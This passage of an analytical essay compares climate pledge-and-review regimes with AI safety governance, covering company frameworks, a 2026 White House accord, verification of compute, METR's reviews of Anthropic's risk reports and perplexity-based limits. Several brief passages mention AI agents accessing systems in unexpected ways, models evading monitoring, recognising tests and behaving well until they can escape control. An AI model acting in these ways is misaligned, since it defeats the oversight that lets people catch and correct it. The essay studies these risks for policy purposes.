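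Some revision is useful, since a framework from 2023 would be a poor guide to the models of 2026. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026. But frequent changes make it hard to hold a company to its commitments unless someone tracks which changes tighten the rules and which loosen them.

### The Chinese commitments

Only one Chinese company, Zhipu, signed the commitments at the Seoul summit. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a separate set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) found that some of the wording was identical to Seoul's. Both groups promised to test their models for severe threats by attacking them, to be open about what the models can do, and to set up internal teams for safety or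 security.

The Chinese companies promised more on data security and open-source models, while the Seoul signatories promised thresholds and a plan for what to do when a model crosses one. Singer suggests that the Chinese government may have found such thresholds too restrictive when it wanted AI to help the economy.

The Chinese pledges may still matter more in China than their wording suggests. A think tank under China's industry ministry announced them, and an industry alliance guided by that ministry led the work on them. Earlier recommendations from the same alliance became the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that ignores such a pledge might therefore expect regulation.

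Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments before the Paris summit. 01.AI and MiniMax did, but neither had published a framework by the end of 2025. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticized Z.ai for leaving its safety strategy entirely to the government. However, Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. No leader of the other eight companies in the index had done so.

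### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its message to the companies as "police yourselves".

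In December, the companies agreed on deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that the controls should stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

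The accord improves on Seoul by requiring outside auditors and by setting several deadlines instead of one. However, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The accord also covers fewer developers. Its six companies had all made the Seoul commitments already, and it leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and every company based outside the United States.

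An earlier White House scheme suggests which companies will comply. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored each company's compliance based on what it had disclosed. The top six, all with at least 66%, were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes guidance on such commitments. That guidance may explain their scores, but so may their size, since large companies have more staff to write public documents.

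### From pledges to law

The White House is considering whether to give its accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Other governments have already given legal force to parts of the Seoul commitments.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. Anthropic supported the bill, while several technology industry groups opposed it or wanted changes, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. Late amendments allowed developers to confidentially send the state's emergency services office summaries of their risk assessments for internal models, instead of publishing them.

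New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act also build on company frameworks. Companies can show that they comply with the EU law by signing a code of practice, which commits them to giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused, but the AI Act applies to companies whether or not they sign.

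Unlike the Seoul commitments, all three sets of rules set deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Developers have 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and between 2 and 15 days under the EU code, depending on the harm. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American states passed modest laws that resembled what companies already did, while stricter bills failed. This counts in favor of voluntary pledges, because they gave legislators something to copy. But a fine for breaking its own framework also gives a company a reason to write a vaguer one. The $1 million fine is also small, since a company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in that much in less than an hour.

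### Would an AI Paris Agreement be too slow?

Some people want governments to go further and make an "AI Paris Agreement". Each country would set its own limits for the developers on its territory, report on them regularly and submit to a collective review, without penalties. Singer described company pledges as scaffolding that could stand until governments built something permanent.

The main advantage of Paris-style pledges for AI is that countries might agree to them. The United States and China are unlikely to let anyone else set limits on their AI industries, but nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, which let each choose its own climate target. Government pledges could also cover companies that never signed the Seoul commitments, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

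Critics answer that AI moves too fast for such a system. The table shows how much the length of tasks AI can complete would grow between reviews if the pace METR measured in November 2026 continued.

| Time between reviews | Growth in task length |
|---|---|
| Three months | 1.8 times |
| Six months | 3.2 times |
| One year | 10 times |
| Two years, as for Paris progress reports | 100 times |
| Five years, as for the Paris stocktake | 100,000 times |

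An AI agreement does not have to copy the five-year Paris cycle, though. The first deadlines under the White House Accord fall 93 days after the signing. Governments could also tie reviews to events by requiring each developer to report before releasing or widely using a much more capable model.

Faster reviews would still leave the response up to the country or company under review. In 2026, Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model because it judged the model too dangerous for unrestricted release. In June it released a related model, Fable 5, with extra safeguards. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend Fable 5, citing national security. A system of pledges could not have imposed that suspension, which lasted less than three weeks.

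Pledges also can't deliver the pause that companies say they would accept. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI would stop only if well-resourced rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on identical terms that outsiders could verify. Under pledge-and-review, each party chooses its own terms. An AI Paris Agreement could help governments collect information and compare developers, but they would need binding rules to stop a dangerous project.

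### What would count as success or failure

The Seoul commitments should be easier to judge than the Paris Agreement because some major developers never signed. Researchers could compare Z.ai with Alibaba, for instance, since both are Chinese and only Z.ai signed. So far the comparison doesn't favor the pledge, because neither company has published a framework and both received a D−. Comparing American signatories with Chinese non-signatories is less informative because the companies also differ in wealth and face different laws.

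Supporters of pledge-and-review would have a strong case if, over the next two years:

- a company delayed or cancelled a profitable model because it had crossed one of the company's own thresholds, while a rival released something similar;
- companies tightened their frameworks at least as often as they loosened them;
- the median score on the criteria used by Stelling and colleagues rose from 18% to near the 54% that best practice would already earn;
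- most of the eight companies without a full framework published one.

The critics would be right if companies kept rewriting thresholds as their models approached them, as xAI appears to have done, or if auditors found violations and nothing changed. They would also have a good case if companies improved only where a law required it. Comparing how a company treats its models inside and outside the EU could show whether they do.

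A record with no broken promises would prove little if no model ever reached a threshold. Outsiders would also need to see what the auditors find, but none of the 12 companies Stelling and colleagues assessed had promised to let outside evaluators publish their results without interference.

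## Measuring emissions and measuring safety

Six companies have agreed to hire auditors under the White House Accord. These auditors matter because many promises about AI are conditional. Anthropic and OpenAI say they would stop only if their rivals stopped too. Governments reason the same way. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes US Vice President JD Vance, who was asked about pausing dangerous AI development and replied that he didn't know, because China might not pause. Nobody can respond to a breach they can't see, so a conditional promise is worth little unless each side can measure what the other does.

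### The cost of finding out late

Suppose one country cheats on the full treaty in the ten-country climate model. It gains 81 a year compared with acting alone, while a country that keeps its word gains 40.5. The others find out after L years and then stop cooperating for good. If a country gives next year a fraction d of the weight of this one, keeping its word is worth 40.5/(1 − d) and cheating is worth 81(1 − d^L)/(1 − d). It keeps its word if

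d^L ≥ 1/2.

If the others take one year to notice, d must be at least 50%. If they take two years, it must be at least 71%, and if they take five, it must be at least 87%.

Late detection does more damage in AI, because a secret project could overtake everyone who paused. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project needs less and less time to reach the level where the frontier was paused, and the other side has less time to respond. The agreement can last only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In one example, it can last 18.9 months. Verified safety research by both sides extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8.

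### How countries count emissions

Countries calculate most of their carbon dioxide emissions from fuel records. Burning a fuel turns nearly all its carbon into carbon dioxide, so a statistician can calculate the emissions by multiplying the energy in the fuel by an emission factor, the carbon dioxide released per unit of energy. The small inventory below, for an invented country, uses the IPCC's default factors.

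| Fuel | Million tonnes burned | Energy per tonne (gigajoules) | CO2 per gigajoule (kg) | Emissions (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 10 | 25.8 | 94.6 | 24.4 |
| Diesel | 2 | 43.0 | 74.1 | 6.4 |
| Natural gas | 4 | 48.0 | 56.1 | 10.8 |
| Total | | | | 41.6 |

Even the common unit of climate policy depends on a convention, the period over which warming is measured. Suppose the country's gas pipes also leak 100,000 tonnes of methane. Under the Paris rules, a tonne of methane counts as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide, based on its warming effect over 100 years, so the leak adds 2.8 million tonnes. Over 20 years, methane's effect is about 80 times that of carbon dioxide, so the leak would add about 8 million tonnes.

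A full national inventory also covers cement, farming, waste and forests. Statisticians can check the fuel figures by comparing the fuel a country produced and imported with the fuel its industries say they used. They can also check one country's coal exports against other countries' import records, which should match. Under the Paris Agreement, outside experts review each country's methods and data, and can ask questions and recommend corrections. Poorer countries may report in less detail.

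### Where the emission figures go wrong

These checks work best for fossil fuels, but even there they can miss large errors. In 2015 China revised its past coal use upward by as much as 17% for some years. In its 2022 report on cutting emissions, the IPCC estimated the uncertainty in global emissions at about 8% for carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry, 30% for methane and 70% for carbon dioxide from land use.

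Methane emissions are hard to measure because a few large leaks cause much of the total, and estimates based on average emissions per well or pipeline miss them. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2022 that the energy sector's methane emissions were about 70% higher than governments had reported.

The land-use data are poor, and governments and scientists also disagree about what to count. Many governments take credit for all the carbon that their managed forests absorb, including growth that would have happened anyway, while most scientific models count only the effect of human activity. The global totals from the two methods differ by several billion tonnes a year. A government can therefore appear to meet a target partly through forest growth that it did not cause.

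An error that recurs every year mostly cancels out when reviewers compare one year with another, so it does less harm than one would expect from these percentages. It matters more when a country changes its method between the years being compared.

Satellites now provide a check on emissions that doesn't rely on governments. They can spot large methane leaks from individual sites. Carbon dioxide is harder to detect because the plume from even a big power station often raises the concentration in the air above it by less than 1%. Detecting a leak also doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. In 2024 the UN reported that governments and companies had responded to only about 1% of the 1,200 alerts from its methane alert system.

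The best example of detecting a violation comes from the ozone treaty. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Scientists used data from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell. Detection was possible because the gas had mixed into air that anyone could sample, whereas a secret training run leaves no comparable trace.

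### What outsiders can measure in AI

According to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than climate change, and companies keep much of the important data to themselves.

| Quantity | What outsiders can check | Connection to catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and electricity | Sales records, inspections, power use | Loose, since the same chips can serve customers or train models |
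| Training compute | Records of what the chips did, if the owner allows access | Closer, but it changes as methods improve |
| Capability | Test results | Closer still, if the model does its best |
| Safety effort | Staff, spending, published methods | Unknown, since effort may not reduce risk |
| Remaining risk | Expert judgment | This is the risk itself, but nobody has a unit for it |

Capability tests stop being useful once models do well on them. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, came out in 2020, when the best model scored 43.9%. Understanding AI reports that GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so even a model that knew every correct answer would not score much above 93%. A limit set in MMLU points would no longer distinguish between frontier models.

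The problem is worse for tests of whether a model might resist human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring this risk, and that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or just taught them to do well on the tests. She thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" while companies make no standardized claims that anyone could check.

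### Checking an AI agreement

Most research on verification therefore concentrates on chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job in two. Inspectors have to confirm that a country's declared computing follows the rules, and that it has no undeclared computing. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to do this:

- security features built into the chips;
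- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that record physical signs of activity, such as power use;
- programs for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- ordinary intelligence work.

The three methods that depend on people could give some assurance with little preparation. A determined government could probably get around the three technical methods until researchers solve a long list of problems.

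Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reach a similar view and give rough timelines. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. One kind of secure processor, which would sit beside an existing chip and check its work, could take less than two years to design and test. The great majority of the methods need years of research before they can be used. The two-year estimate dates from November 2024. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues still described many of the technologies as unbuilt or untested.

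Current plans still rely mostly on people. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI chips, of which seven use on-site inspectors and four use monitoring devices on or near the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes recording all the data that enters or leaves a cluster of chips. This would give inspectors raw evidence of what the cluster did, but they would still have to work out whether the rules allowed it.

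The records could work like an emissions inventory. A data center with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 95% of that time, which leaves 360,000 chip-hours unexplained. If a forbidden training run takes 5 million chip-hours, the data center would need about 14 months to complete one using only the unexplained hours. Twenty such data centers working together could do it in three weeks.

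An error of 5% is good by the standards of emissions accounting, and the missing tonnes would add 5% to the damage. In AI, the missing 5% could be an entire dangerous project. Scher and Thiergart expect cheats to spread their training over many sites for this reason, and warn that inspectors may have to watch data centers with as few as 5,000 chips. As one remedy, they favor limiting how much data can flow between small groups of chips, so that the chips could still answer users' questions but couldn't efficiently train a large model together.

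A cap on compute limits AI progress less as methods improve, so a halt might also have to cover research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with such a ban, including search warrants and reviews of training code. Some aren't ready, and Scher thinks some may turn out to be undesirable. Ideas are easier to hide than chips, and a government would need much more intrusive powers to search for them.

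### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The field is far from having a common unit for risk, as companies' own risk reports show. In its headings, Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* calls it "very unlikely" that the company's models have severe, pervasive misalignment (pursuing goals the developers did not intend) that the company doesn't know about, and "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if they did. A reader who takes these phrases to mean 1% and 80% gets a remaining risk of 0.2%, while one who takes them to mean 10% and 60% gets 4%, 20 times as high.

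METR published a review of this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

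That last point is the most serious, because a measure that reads low whatever the danger provides little information. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and a company reports low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. A report of low risk should then reduce an outsider's estimate of the chance that the risk is high only from 10% to 7.6%.

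The reviewers had access only to the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. It redacted nothing and asked for minor changes. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than readers outside the company would have concluded from the public evidence.

Two other METR reviews, on the risk from AI that automates research, follow the same pattern. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February report that this risk was very low, but largely because of evidence that appeared later. It found the report's own evidence inadequate. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR had much more access for its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic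 risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

An emissions reviewer who doubts a total can recalculate it from fuel statistics, but METR's staff have to judge an argument, and another team might judge it differently. Better access helps, and Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations about as much as its own risk teams have. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also proposes to report how much of its AI research AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. These figures would be useful for showing how fast the company is moving and how closely it monitors its AI, but they wouldn't measure the level of risk.

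### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a number that every developer could report. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants companies to compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the words that actually came next probabilities of p₁ to p_N, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N, and perplexity = e^loss.

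Suppose a model gave the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity, for which lower is better, is 4, meaning that it was as uncertain on average as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words.

Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. According to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start. OpenAI did publish scores for its own models, which were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and less than 0.8 for its latest models. These must be on a logarithmic scale, since perplexity can't go below 1.

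Perplexity would reveal improvements that come from better training methods, which counting compute would miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason.

The main weakness is that perplexity covers only pretraining. Developers then improve their models with reinforcement learning, which rewards the models for solving problems. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models became far more capable. A limit on perplexity would not have prevented any of that progress.

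Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The Chinese news report 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his figures:

- Loss misses what models learn after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 and a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so a limit would have stopped the weaker model first.
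- Developers could change their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost.
- A limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because models split text into different pieces. If two models each have a total loss of 200 on the same passage, one that splits it into 100 pieces has a loss of 2 per piece, while one that splits it into 80 has a loss of 2.5. Scoring every model per character on the same secret text would fix this. Even then, the model with the lower perplexity may be less accurate, a problem raised in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026). Suppose one model answers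 nine of ten yes-or-no questions correctly with 99% confidence, but gives the right answer to the tenth only a 0.1% chance. Another answers eight correctly with 55% confidence and gives the right answer a 45% chance on the other two. The first model is more accurate, but its perplexity is higher, at 2.01 compared with 1.89 for the second.

Kaplan would track three things in addition to loss: how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. This would be better than tracking loss alone, but all three are harder to measure, and a company trying to stay under a limit would have reason to make its model score low on each of them.

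### Tradable permits for compute

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, by Christoph on the World Economic Forum's website, is the most direct copy of a climate policy. It proposes a cap on the total compute used for high-stakes training runs, with permits that developers could trade. The model is the European Union's carbon market, which issued too many permits at first, but the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47%. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the AI version.

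The permits would be weighted by risk. Suppose a training run uses 100 units of compute and a permit costs $1 million. A developer whose safeguards earn it a multiplier of 0.5 needs 50 permits, while a careless one with a multiplier of 1.5 needs 150. The careful developer pays $100 million less, which is a strong commercial reason to be careful. If the multipliers were accurate, this would solve much of the free-riding problem, because developers would pay for the danger they impose on others.

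But the multiplier has to be based on risk, the one thing in the scheme that nobody can measure well. METR could not confirm Anthropic's safety even with deep knowledge of that one company, and an evaluator whose rating was worth $100 million would face heavy pressure to be generous. Christoph acknowledges that compute is not the same as harm and that developers might split training runs to stay below the threshold.

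Trading could also let one developer collect enough permits to train a dangerous system. Suppose such a system takes 250 units to train, and three developers hold 100 unweighted permits each. None of them can train it with its own permits, but one that buys 150 from the others can. An AI permit market would therefore need a ceiling on each training run as well as a cap on the total, and the ceiling would provide most of the protection.

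### The missing emission factor

Christoph compares metering compute to measuring carbon at the smokestack, but it is closer to measuring the fuel that goes into the furnace. Measuring fuel works for climate because a stable factor converts it into emissions. Burning a gigajoule of a given type of coal released the same amount of carbon dioxide in 1990 as it does now. AI has no such factor, because better software reaches the same capability with less compute, as Epoch AI points out, and estimating risk from capability is a matter of judgment.

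Measuring compute is still enough for some agreements. If two countries promise to halt large training runs, inspectors need to know only whether the chips are being used for training, not how dangerous the result would be. Once inspectors have the necessary access and equipment, counting compute could support a promise to stop if the other side stops, but not a promise to keep risk as low as the other side does. Baker and colleagues make the same distinction, warning that a country could obey a verified limit on compute and still defeat its purpose.

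A test that predicts how often a model will cause serious trouble in real use would change this. Evaluators could publish a predicted rate before each release, such as one attempt to evade monitoring per million tasks, then compare it with the company's records. If the predictions proved accurate for several generations of models at several companies, regulators would have something like an emission factor for AI, and a basis for Christoph's multipliers.

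Companies handle enough tasks to measure the rate of small failures directly. An evaluator needs about 3 million tasks without a given failure to be 95% confident that its rate is below one in a million. But a record of small failures may not predict a catastrophe, especially if a model behaves well until it has a real chance to escape control. Anthropic's Risk Report also lists the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes. A reliable way to detect from a model's internal workings when it recognizes a test would therefore be more useful than another capability test.
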